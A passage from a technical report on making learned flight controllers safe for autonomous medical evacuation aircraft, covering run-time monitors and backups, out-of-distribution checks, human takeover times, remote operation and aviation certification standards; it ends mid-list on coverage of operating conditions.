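4. A switch sends the learned controller's command to the actuators if everything is within limits, and the backup's command if not.

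The monitor, switch and backup must meet the *design assurance level* that the learned function would have needed. In aviation, this level runs from A (for the most severe failures) to E and sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function, given the harm its failure could cause. The backup can perform worse than the learned controller. But at every combination of speed, height and other conditions in which the learned controller operates, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, developers must build it or prohibit flight in those conditions.

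ASTM intends the arrangement to let developers change the learned function after approval without repeating most of the certification. This would help with retraining, which resets the count of clean flights to zero. Evidence about an unchanged backup stays valid as long as the new policy cannot put the aircraft in states the backup was not designed for.

### When to hand over

If the monitor waits until the aircraft breaks a limit, it may be too late for the backup to help. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. The learned controller may keep flying only while

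Reach(x, τ) ⊆ S

where x is the current state and Reach(x, τ) contains every state the aircraft could get into within τ seconds, whatever the learned controller commands. The delay τ includes the age of the sensor data, the computing time, the wait until the next check and the time the actuators take to respond.

Slagel, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial AId Closeout Report*, the final report of a NASA project, divide the proof of such a system into three parts:

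- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for using the learned controller holds or the backup could take over safely.
- While the learned controller flies, with checks at most τ seconds apart, both of those things remain true.
- Once the backup takes over, it keeps the aircraft safe indefinitely.

The team worked out this rule in a theorem prover, using fairly simple drone examples. Only the third part of the rule requires a proof about the backup's control law, which can be much simpler than the neural network.

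Suppose an evacuation helicopter is flying at 40 metres per second, about 78 knots, straight towards a valley wall. The backup's only manoeuvre is a level turn. To turn parallel to the wall, the helicopter needs a distance equal to its turn radius, so the monitor must hand over at a distance of at least

d = vτ + v²/(g tan φ) + m

where v is the closing speed, φ the bank angle and m a safety margin. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the helicopter covers 60 metres before it starts to turn. At a bank of 30 degrees, the turn takes another 283 metres. Adding a margin of 50 metres gives a handover distance of 393 metres. At 60 degrees of bank, the distance is only 204 metres, but the turn puts a load of 2 g on the patient. The gentler the backup has to be, the earlier it must take over.

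The sensors must also detect the obstacle in time. If the lidar detects the wall only at 300 metres, a backup limited to 30 degrees cannot guarantee the turn at 40 metres per second, and the helicopter would have to slow to about 34 metres per second. An approaching obstacle leaves even less time. If a hostile drone approaches at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is 70 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by 105 metres during the delay alone.

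Once the danger has passed, the switch can return control to the learned controller. If it does so at the same limit that triggered the handover, control may pass back and forth several times a second. Designers therefore usually require the aircraft to be well inside the limit before the switch returns control.

### Auto GCAS and its recorded saves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a run-time monitor that already protects F-16 pilots by pulling the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. These crashes usually happen when the pilot of a normally working aircraft loses consciousness or their sense of direction. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and whose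 aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) reports that the system saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a similar way.

*Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ because one is older. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but a list of saves cannot confirm that figure because it omits the crashes the system failed to prevent.

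These saves are good evidence that an automatic monitor can take over from a pilot in time, but not evidence about learned controllers, because the F-16s were flying conventionally. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than an evacuation monitor would, because terrain doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. An evacuation aircraft has to land on every mission, and a monitor that pulled up whenever the ground was close would prevent that. To tell a good approach from a bad one, the monitor would have to account for the slope, the dust, the people nearby and the patient's condition.

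### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers can easily set a limit on distance to a wall, but many failures of a learned controller, such as a perception network misreading a dust cloud, have no comparable measure. Developers can instead monitor whether the network's input resembles its training data. An input that does not is called an *out-of-distribution input*.

One method stores the network's internal representation of each training example, which is a list of numbers, and measures the distance from a new input's representation to the nearest stored one. Another trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their outputs differ. The networks should agree on inputs similar to the training data, which constrained all of them, and differ more on other inputs.

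*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) applied the second method to a simulated drone that flies through forests by camera. Five small networks each predict what will follow from the camera image, and the drone brakes if their predictions differ too much. The drone crashed 27 times in a recorded series of 36 missions, and the braking was not active in the last second before any of those crashes.

Lee points out that all five networks share one encoder, which turns the image into numbers. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene the same numbers as a familiar one, the networks will agree confidently on a wrong prediction. Lee flew no missions in unfamiliar conditions, so the crashes do not test this weakness directly. But they happened in forests that resembled those in training, which shows that agreement between networks is a poor sign of safety even in familiar surroundings.

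An early version of Lee's safety software used a more sensitive check, which limited the drone to 1 metre per second whenever disagreement rose above a lower threshold. This limit was active for an average of 18 seconds per mission and caused some flights to run out of time, so Lee turned it off.

How familiar an input is does not reliably show whether it is safe. A helicopter pad in a new colour may be far from anything in the training data and still be safe to land on. The soldier's waving in the earlier example looks familiar but is a warning.

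### Conformal prediction and a flight-test monitor

An out-of-distribution score needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a way of choosing one with a known error rate. It takes scores from N past cases and asks where a new score will fall among them. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, the new score has an equal chance of taking any of the N + 1 possible ranks. Therefore

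P(new score ≤ k-th smallest past score) ≥ k/(N + 1)

With 19 past scores, for example, the new score has at least a 95 per cent chance of not exceeding the highest of them, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used this result to warn test pilots when to abandon a manoeuvre. Members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School supplied a model of an aircraft's sideways motion, with uncertain parameters. In simulation, a pilot pushes the rudder fully one way for a second and then the other way. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the researchers varied the parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs.

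From the last three measurements, the monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then calculates

score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score means the predicted state resembles runs that went wrong. To miss at most 10 per cent of unsafe runs, the monitor sets its threshold at the 46th lowest score among the 50 unsafe examples and warns the pilot when a score is at or below it. The team built the monitor from ten different sets of simulated runs and tested it on 500 more, and it stayed within the chosen miss rates.

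The number of unsafe examples limits how low the guaranteed miss rate can be. With 50 examples, it cannot go below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A guarantee of one miss in 1,000 would take 999 unsafe runs, which is practical only in a simulator. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Only one of the alternatives that Feldman and colleagues tried matched or beat their method at leaving safe flights alone, and it compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the limit. Engineers who can write the limit down may not need a learned notion of danger.

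Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft can be treated as one more draw from the simulator's range of parameters. An aircraft that has just lost part of its tail to shrapnel is not such a draw, so the guaranteed 10 per cent no longer applies. A change of enemy tactics or a retrained policy can also break the condition. The method is therefore sound for the ordinary uncertainty of flight testing but gives no guarantee in a new kind of emergency. It has run only in simulation, on a simple linear model.

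### Monitoring a camera at an emergency scene

NASA's Aerial AId came closer to medical use. The project aimed to put computer vision on small drones that would reach an emergency before the ambulance and report where people were and whether they were standing or lying down. Slagel and colleagues designed monitors that would check the vision software for several kinds of implausible result:

| Check | Example of a suspect result |
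|---|---|
| Size | a person who fills 100 pixels when the drone is at 300 feet |
| Stability | someone who alternates between standing and lying several times in a short period |
| Persistence | a person who appears in only a few frames |
| Agreement | one method reports that a person is standing, another that the same person is lying |
| Image quality | a picture washed out by too much light |

These checks do not require a model of everything the camera might encounter, and a landing aircraft could use them too. If a "person" detection disappears for two frames and returns, the aircraft should not treat the ground as clear in between.

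The prototype examined ten frames at a time and showed an operator the uncertainty of each detection by changing the colour and transparency of the box around the object. In one test image, the vision software labelled a restaurant sign as a pedestrian. The team built only a few of the planned monitors, mostly ones that estimate uncertainty with a second neural network. NASA closed the parent programme nine months into the work, before the team could fly the system, so there is no measured detection or false alarm rate.

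Aerial AId also shows why the Simplex idea works poorly for perception. A simple backup controller can level an aircraft, but no simple, verified program can find a person in a picture when the neural network fails. NASA therefore planned to send doubtful images to a human reviewer and perhaps later to a larger classifier on the ground. A pilotless aircraft with a jammed radio could reach neither, so its backup could only change the flight, for example by breaking off the landing.

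### A shield on a simulated drone

In a November 2026 version of the study, Lee measured how much a monitor can improve a poor learned controller. The controller was a drone policy trained to imitate an expert planner, and it mostly repeated its own previous command instead of responding to the camera. Lee added a *shield*, a program with no learned parts that sits between the policy and the autopilot.

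The shield remembers every obstacle point that the depth camera has measured in the last 15 seconds, because the camera covers only 73 degrees and obstacles beside the drone quickly leave its view. It then limits how fast the drone can approach each nearby point, using a barrier function. If h is the distance to the point in metres, minus a margin of 0.55, the limit in metres per second is

approach speed ≤ min(1.5h, √(6h))

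At h = 1 metre, the drone can approach an obstacle at up to 1.5 metres per second. The shield removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle, so the drone can still slide past it. The shield also slows sideways and backward movement outside the camera's view. If the drone still gets too close to an obstacle, the shield takes full control and backs the drone up along the path it has just flown.

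Lee flew the best policy on the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crashed | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Ran out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| Other | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

Five other policies gained about as much, between 30 and 34 percentage points. The gain is far too large to be chance, but more than one mission in five still ended in a crash. Many missions that would have crashed were delayed instead. Those that ran out of time had typically reached 71 per cent of their waypoints. With a bleeding patient aboard, some of those missions would count as failures even without a crash.

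In early trials, the first version of the shield reduced crashes on 36 missions from 27 to 11, but it was in control in ten of those 11. Eight of the ten were collisions with obstacles beside or behind the camera. After Lee revised the shield, nine crashes remained, and it was in control in seven of them. Because a backup takes over in the worst situations, testing it only in easy ones is not enough.

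Lee proves that the drone will never come too close to a single fixed obstacle if it follows its commanded velocity exactly. But the simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then approached the new velocity gradually, with a lag of half a second. The shield looks 0.4 seconds ahead to compensate for this delayed response, but Lee states that the shield has no safety guarantee.

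All the results come from simulated forests of stationary vertical trunks, with no wind or moving obstacles. The drone averaged about 1.2 metres per second, or walking pace. Lee revised the shield after flying 36 of the 180 test missions, although success on the other 144 was practically the same, at 52.1 per cent. All six policies had success rates between 43 and 52 per cent with the shield, so the shield may account for most of the performance. Lee plans to test the shield with a simple controller that just heads for the next waypoint, which would show whether the neural network contributes anything.

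### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one flight in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous flights but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million flights, 100 are dangerous and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is right is

P(danger | alarm) = 99/(99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

A better detection rate would barely change this, because nearly all the alarms come from the much larger number of safe flights. For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 flights. That is a strict requirement because the monitor checks ten times a second, or 18,000 times in a half-hour flight. If errors are independent, even the 1 per cent rate allows only about one false alarm in 1.8 million checks.

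Whether a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the backup only makes a wider turn, 100 unnecessary turns for each necessary one do little harm. If every alarm ends the evacuation, the monitor can cause more deaths than it prevents. For the earlier hypothetical casualty, aborting a safe flight raises the risk of death from 10 to 40 per cent, so about 100 false alarms in 10,000 flights would cause about 30 additional deaths. Preventing the one crash would save 0.6 of a life on average, because the patient would still not be evacuated and would face the same 40 per cent risk of death.

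The balance reverses under fire. If one flight in 20 would crash, the monitor detects about 49.5 of the 50 dangerous flights in every 1,000 and raises 9.5 false alarms, so 84 per cent of its alarms are right. Aborting on these alarms saves about 30 lives and loses about three. Developers therefore cannot judge a monitor by its detection and false alarm rates alone, and they may need a different threshold for dangerous sectors than for quiet ones.

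Auto GCAS limits false alarms by acting late. According to Air Combat Command, its design rules require it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A fighter can wait because it can pull up very hard. An evacuation aircraft that must protect a patient from acceleration has to act earlier, when the danger is less certain, so it will have more false alarms.

### Choosing a backup with a patient aboard

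Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German research project on cargo aircraft in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated area. The backup can be this drastic for cargo, but on a medical evacuation flight it would sacrifice the patient.

The gentler options can also do harm. A multirotor can hover while it waits for a sensor to recover or a radio link to return, as StarGate did when jamming cut its link, but hovering drains its battery and makes it an easy target. A Caravan cannot hover and would have to circle. Meanwhile, the patient keeps bleeding. If a patient would collapse after losing 2 litres of blood and is losing 20 millilitres a minute, their reserve falls by 0.01 every minute, so ten minutes of waiting would take it from 0.5 to the critical value of 0.4.

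Landing at once removes the risk of a crash from height, but may leave an immobile soldier in a minefield with nobody to treat them. Turning back is reasonable on the way out, though it leaves the casualty waiting. On the way home, turning back returns the patient to the front line. A sensible backup would therefore choose its response based on the phase of flight, the threat, the remaining battery and the patient's condition. Each of these factors adds to the software that must meet the highest assurance level and reduces the simplicity that made the backup trustworthy. Nagarajan and colleagues say that choosing between several monitors and backups needs more research. ASTM allows a person to act as the backup, which helps only if someone is available and has time to respond.

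Damage can make the monitor and the backup fail together. Suppose a hit limits the helicopter in the valley to 15 degrees of bank. Its turn radius grows from 283 to 609 metres, but the monitor still hands over at 393 metres from the wall, and the backup flies into the wall. Developers could make the monitor always hand over at 719 metres, which leaves room for the damaged aircraft's wider turn, but this would cause many unnecessary interventions in narrow valleys. Alternatively, the software could estimate in flight how well the aircraft still responds, but that estimate would need the same level of assurance as the monitor, because the monitor would depend on it.

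The learned controller may sometimes fly a damaged aircraft better than the backup does. A policy trained with thousands of random rotor faults might keep a damaged drone level, while a backup designed for an intact drone would roll it over. A monitor that detects only unusual motion would then switch to the worse controller. To prevent this, developers have to test both controllers on the same damage and allow the switch only where the backup does better.

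## Whether a medic or remote operator can take over

Developers often assume that a person will handle whatever the learned controller and its automatic backup cannot. That person might be a medic in the cabin, an operator at a ground station or a soldier at the landing site. On the drones that have carried casualties in Ukraine, the only person aboard is the patient, so anyone taking over has to do so from the ground.

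A takeover has five steps, and the aircraft keeps moving during all of them. An alert, or a change in how the aircraft is flying, has to reach the person, who must then turn their attention to it, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and act.

### How long a takeover takes

Even trained pilots with their hands near the controls need several seconds to respond to an emergency. In *Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies*, Chappelow and Smith (1999) timed military and civil pilots in Chinook, S61N and Super Puma simulators. Most of the pilots believed they were on a routine training sortie. The researchers recorded when each pilot first moved the correct control, which marks the end of the first four steps, and when the response was complete.

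| Failure | First movement, mean | First movement, 90th percentile | Complete response, mean | Complete response, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All engine power | 1.1–2.2 s | 2.1–3.0 s | 2.3–4.1 s | 4.4–5.7 s |
| Tail rotor control | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 2.6 s | 4.7 s |
| Tail rotor drive | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 4.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Autopilot, in the hover | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 1.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Autopilot, in cruise | 1.6 s | 2.4 s | 2.2 s | 2.6 s |

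The ranges in the first row cover the three helicopter types. For the autopilot failures, the last two columns give the time until the unwanted pitching stopped.

If the pilot did nothing, a total power failure became unrecoverable after 3.8 seconds in the Chinook, 5.4 in the Super Puma and 10 in the S61N. In every type, a tenth of the pilots needed at least 4.4 seconds to finish lowering the collective lever to preserve rotor speed. A Chinook pilot that slow might still recover, because lowering the lever partway helps, but would have almost no time to spare. Designers at the time commonly allowed for a delay of one second in cruise and 0.3 seconds in other phases of flight. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which published the study, agreed that these allowances did not fit the results.

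Attention also affected how fast pilots reacted to the autopilot failures. They reacted four times as fast in the hover, where they were watching the aircraft's attitude closely, as in cruise. A medic looking for a vein pays far less attention to the flight than the pilots did in either phase.

Drivers of partly automated cars are closer to the medic's position, because they have stopped driving and may be doing something else. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than the mean, so a system designed around the average will give the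 slowest drivers too little time to take over.

In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while talking on the phone added at most 0.4 seconds. This suggests a complicated scene delayed them more than conversation did. Tasks that occupy the hands or eyes are worse. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, associates handheld devices and visual tasks with slower takeovers. It associates faster takeovers with alerts by sound or vibration, and with having already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Treating a patient occupies the hands and eyes, and unlike these drivers, the medic has never learned to operate the vehicle.

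Earlier warnings help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly when given more time, and that they may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The researchers propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

Suppose a medic needs 15 seconds to leave the patient, read a display and choose a turn. The helicopter from the earlier valley example, flying at 40 metres per second, covers 600 metres in that time. The gentle turn takes another 283 metres and the safety margin is 50, so the alert would have to come 933 metres from the wall, compared with 393 for the automatic monitor. If the lidar detects the wall only at 300 metres, the helicopter hits it 7.5 seconds later, before the medic has chosen a turn.

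Many emergencies develop more slowly than this. AirMed&Rescue reports that a significant number of the events that startled helicopter crews left them enough time to apply a basic management method. Low fuel or a closed hospital landing pad usually leaves minutes to respond, and a medic without flying skills may be able to help.

### Medics in a simulated autonomous helicopter

Georgia Tech researchers tested this directly in *Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters* (Doda, Feigh and colleagues, 2025). In a simulator, 22 people with emergency medical, nursing or medical qualifications but no aviation training cared for a patient while an AI pilot flew. They faced a medical emergency, an empty fuel tank, a miscalibrated pressure sensor and an engine failure. The researchers measured response times and other aspects of performance, and collected subjective ratings.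 They concluded that medical staff new to the task could carry out evacuations effectively with an AI pilot, even when something unforeseen happened, and that medics perceived and managed the various emergencies differently.

The published abstract doesn't describe what the medics had to do when the engine failed. It also gives no response times, error rates or count of failed missions, so the result can't be compared with the times in the table above. None of the listed emergencies is a failure of the AI pilot, although a miscalibrated sensor could cause it to make errors. Even if all 22 medics had succeeded every time, the true share of medics who would fail could still be as high as about 14 per cent, by the rule of three.

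An earlier presentation from the same group, Agbeyibor (2024), in *Human AI Collaboration*, gives more detail about the simulator and preliminary results from ten participants, nine emergency medical technicians and one doctor. It is unclear whether these ten are among the 22. The patient was a premature baby in an incubator who needed heart surgery, and the flight took place under overcast skies at rush hour. Participants dealt with the AI pilot through one touchscreen and used another display to monitor and log the baby's vital signs. There were four scenarios:

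- a baseline flight
- an unmarked obstacle at the landing zone
- a weather emergency
- a deterioration in the patient's condition

To represent medical work, the simulator repeatedly prompted participants to enter the patient's heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The team measured the delay before the first button press and the length of the task, and counted data entry errors. Participants also rated their workload on a seven-point scale and wore sensors for heart rate, breathing, eye movement and hand movement.

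Agbeyibor reports that all the scenarios ended in successful missions and that the workload seemed reasonable. But workload rose in the more complex scenarios, and performance on the logging task began to fall. A count of crashes would not show this decline, which on a real flight would affect the patient. The simulator may also underestimate the conflict between the two jobs, because typing numbers is much easier to interrupt than controlling a haemorrhage. Participants asked for a speech interface to keep their hands free, more insight into the AI pilot's decisions, and an AI pilot trained to recognise the critical phases of medical care.

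The group's clearest example of a failed takeover comes from maritime surveillance. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 volunteers play an analyst who classifies ships from an aircraft with an automated pilot. In one mode, the analyst had to steer the aircraft around armed ships. In the other, the automated pilot used barrier functions to avoid them, which greatly reduced damage when there were many ships.

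Sometimes, however, the ships left no path that satisfied every barrier. The automated pilot then flew into weapons range without alerting the participants, so the sequence failed at its first step. Participants who did not reroute it by hand took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues see this as over-reliance on automation that nearly always worked.

With many ships on the map, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a test of situation awareness in the manual-avoidance mode, compared with 44.4 per cent in the automatic mode. Part of that gap may come from the test, because each mode had a different question: how many red targets had appeared (manual) and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships (automatic). Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how much participants looked at the control station. If awareness did fall, it fell while they were still watching the screen, so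 a system that only checks where a medic is looking would miss the decline.

### Talking an untrained crew member down

In January 2018, the pilot of an Air Evac Lifeteam helicopter, an American air ambulance, became incapacitated in flight. *How Air Evac Lifeteam is helping crews prepare for a pilot incapacitation* (Head, 2019) describes how a paramedic climbed to the front while a recently installed autopilot kept the aircraft stable. The pilot eventually recovered enough to land in a field. Staff at the company's operations centre had received the mayday call but did not know how to help.

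Air Evac then wrote a script modelled on the way emergency dispatchers talk bystanders through chest compressions. A ground specialist uses it to talk a nurse or paramedic through using the autopilot to reach an airport and make a run-on landing, in which the helicopter touches down while still moving forward, like an aeroplane. The first version took about a month, and refining it took another eight or nine months. The specialists, many of them pilots, were poor stand-ins for a frightened novice, so they practised on colleagues who answer the phones, who learned faster than expected.

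The simulator runs also showed that one instruction was dangerous. The specialists had been telling people to slow to around 50 knots, but the autopilot disengages below 45. The helicopter often slowed below that limit before anyone on the ground could radio a correction, and usually came down out of control short of the runway. Raising the touchdown speed to 65 knots solved this in every later run.

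Air Evac's specialists now practise about once a month, and all its medical crew have had video training on the equipment. The talk-down script still needs a working autopilot, a radio link, a crew member who can leave the patient, and an airport within reach. Few of these are available at a forward collection site under fire. Air Evac also prepared for losing the pilot while the automation still works. If a learned low-level controller fails, the automation is lost and the medic can't fly the aircraft, so a talk-down could help only if a separate conventional autopilot still worked.

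### Remote operators

A remote operator can be a trained pilot and has no patient to treat. Remote operators have flown some of the Ukrainian evacuations. But they depend on a radio link, which adds delay.

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes 0.24 seconds to travel from the aircraft to the operator, and the operator's command takes another 0.24 seconds to return. The total delay is 0.48 seconds, not counting video processing or human reaction time. A patient on a 5-metre winch cable swings with a period of 4.5 seconds, so the operator's corrections would lag the swing by 38 degrees, using up most of the usual 45-degree phase margin. An operator can still choose a destination over such a link, but should leave damping the swing to onboard software.

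Direct radio avoids the satellite delay but needs an almost clear line between the antennas. Over flat ground, its range in kilometres is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast, an operator can reach an aircraft at 90 metres from about 52 kilometres away. If the landing site is 40 kilometres away, the aircraft drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 43 metres, and the operator loses contact for the rest of the landing unless another aircraft relays the signal. Hills make this worse.

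Jamming can cut the link at any height, as it briefly did for StarGate's pilot, and the enemy is most likely to jam where the aircraft is already in danger. An estimate of how often an operator will rescue the aircraft must therefore use the link's reliability during emergencies, which may be much lower than its average. If the link works in 60 per cent of emergencies, and the operator notices 90 per cent of those in time and takes the right action in 80 per cent of the cases noticed, the operator saves 43 per cent of the flights in emergencies.

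Armed forces may also want one operator to supervise several aircraft. Suppose each aircraft needs the operator's full attention for a tenth of its flight. If one of five aircraft has an emergency, the chance that at least one of the other four needs attention at that moment is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, if the demands are independent. Bad weather or jamming would affect several aircraft at once and make overlapping demands more common.

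Good automation also gives the operator less practice. If one flight in 10,000 has a serious emergency, someone who supervises five flights a day would face one about every five and a half years. Chappelow and Smith note that people react more slowly to rare signals, and the pilots in their study responded differently after the first exposure in a session. Simulator sessions like Air Evac's can maintain the skill, though a trainee who knows an emergency is coming will be more alert than an operator in the sixth hour of a quiet shift.

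### Setting goals and refusing landings

People can contribute a great deal without flying the aircraft. A medic can send it to a nearer hospital, refuse a landing site or ask for a gentler ride while software handles the controls. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, also distinguishes between kinds of human oversight. The Georgia Tech medics did much of their work by giving instructions like these, so their success may be best understood as success in directing the aircraft rather than flying it.

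The group's surveillance experiments also support this. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), 27 people worked with four kinds of AI pilot, apparently in the same experiment as the 28 participants above. Under heavy load, they had the best situation awareness when the AI suggested search routes for them to accept or veto. Having to judge each suggestion seems to have kept them informed. They became frustrated when another version changed their routes without explanation.

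Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, studied how to prepare people for this role. Sixty participants, nearly all of them regular video game players, directed a rule-based aircraft by setting its priorities, giving it waypoints or telling it to hold. Some first read a six-page description of the aircraft, some practised with it, and the rest had only basic instructions. Those who read the description adopted sophisticated strategies soonest but became too cautious to score highly. Those who practised took more risks and experimented more, but reported a weaker understanding of how the aircraft worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the description with practice. In an evacuation, a medic who has studied a long list of the aircraft's weaknesses may similarly become too cautious and refuse landings that the patient needs.

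An abort button helps only if the medic can press it in time. Suppose an aircraft descends at 1.5 metres per second and a medic takes 5 seconds to notice a soldier underneath and press the button. The aircraft drops 7.5 metres in that time and, if it can slow at 2 metres per second squared, needs about another half metre to stop. The button therefore works only for hazards that appear while the aircraft is more than about 8 metres above them, and the onboard monitor has to react to any that appear closer than that.

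Letting people overrule the software's refusal to land is riskier than letting them abort, but it could save more patients. TALOS, the resupply helicopter software, rejected a landing site because Marines had marked it with sandbags, and someone on the ground could have corrected that in seconds. But an exhausted soldier with the same authority could direct the aircraft into a wire. Developers could let people overrule how the software classifies an object, such as sandbags or brush, while keeping fixed limits on slope and rotor clearance.

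Designers also have to decide what the aircraft does when nobody answers a request, such as one asking a medic to approve a landing site. If silence counts as consent, a medic busy with a failing airway will approve every site without looking, but if it counts as refusal, the aircraft will circle while the patient bleeds. A reasonable compromise is to land without an answer only at sites the software rates as clearly safe, and to request approval for the others early, while the aircraft still has the fuel to go elsewhere.

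## What civil and military authorities require

Before a learned controller may fly an aircraft carrying patients, a legal authority must accept the evidence that it is safe. For civil air ambulances, that authority is an aviation regulator such as the FAA or EASA. Armed forces approve their own aircraft, which Europe's civil aviation rules do not cover. All these authorities start from methods developed for hand-written software.

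### How conventional flight software earns approval

Engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if each function stopped working or gave wrong output that nobody noticed. The worst outcome sets the design assurance level. The table below shows the levels for large aeroplanes. Its last two columns come from DO-178C, the software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept.

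| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | every condition within every decision |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | no set amount |
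| E | none | none | 0 | no set amount |

For these limits, regulators accept a disciplined process in place of a measured software failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculated that measuring the rate would take far too long at level A.

That process depends on *traceability*. A requirement on the aircraft, such as not descending onto people, leads to requirements on the landing system, then to detailed software requirements, and then to lines of code. Engineers must be able to trace these links in both directions and show a test for each requirement.

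They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose one line reads

stop the descent if height < 30 and (dust or person)

At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Height below 30 m | Dust | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | stop |
| no | yes | no | continue |
| yes | no | no | continue |
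| yes | no | yes | stop |

The first two rows differ only in height, the first and third only in dust, and the last two only in the person. If no test runs a particular line of code, the engineers have forgotten a test, forgotten a requirement, or left in code that nobody asked for.

### Where the trail ends

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes these links as broken for a learned function. Engineers can still write requirements for the function as a whole, but below that level there are only the network's weights. If one weight is 1.37, nobody can say which requirement it serves or what would go wrong if it were 1.36. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways a network can fail, as a conventional failure analysis requires.

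Measuring code coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a workable approval route.

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, planned activities to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the trained model performs well on new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. In the first V, developers specify the data, collect and check them, train the model and test it on data they had set aside. In the second, they convert the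 model for the flight computer and verify that it still performs as it did on the training machine. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2025) builds its framework around the same process.

EASA's guidance also calls for a quantified bound on how well the model generalises. A simple one for a classifier is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

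where n is the number of independent test examples and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If a detector errs on 1 per cent of 10,000 test images, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 2.2 per cent. Reducing the added margin from 1.2 points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million images. Tighter formulas exist for rare errors, but all of them assume that the test images come from the same conditions as those in service and that developers did not use them for tuning. Ten thousand frames from 50 landings are not 10,000 independent examples, because neighbouring frames look almost alike.

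### Covering the declared conditions

Developers cannot trace a network's behaviour to requirements, so they have to show that they tested it throughout its operational design domain. EASA's guidelines require complete coverage, with proof that the domain contains no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). This is impractical when there are many conditions, because the number of combinations is too large. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a method that combines four ways to reduce that number.

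A hypothetical landing shows how each one could help. Its domain has eight conditions (air pressure, temperature, air density, load, wind, ground surface, dust and height), each with ten levels, which makes 100 million combinations.

1. *Grouping.* The developers put the four conditions that affect lift (pressure, temperature, density and load) in one group, and the four that affect the approach in another. They test every combination within a group but not across groups, which leaves 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000.
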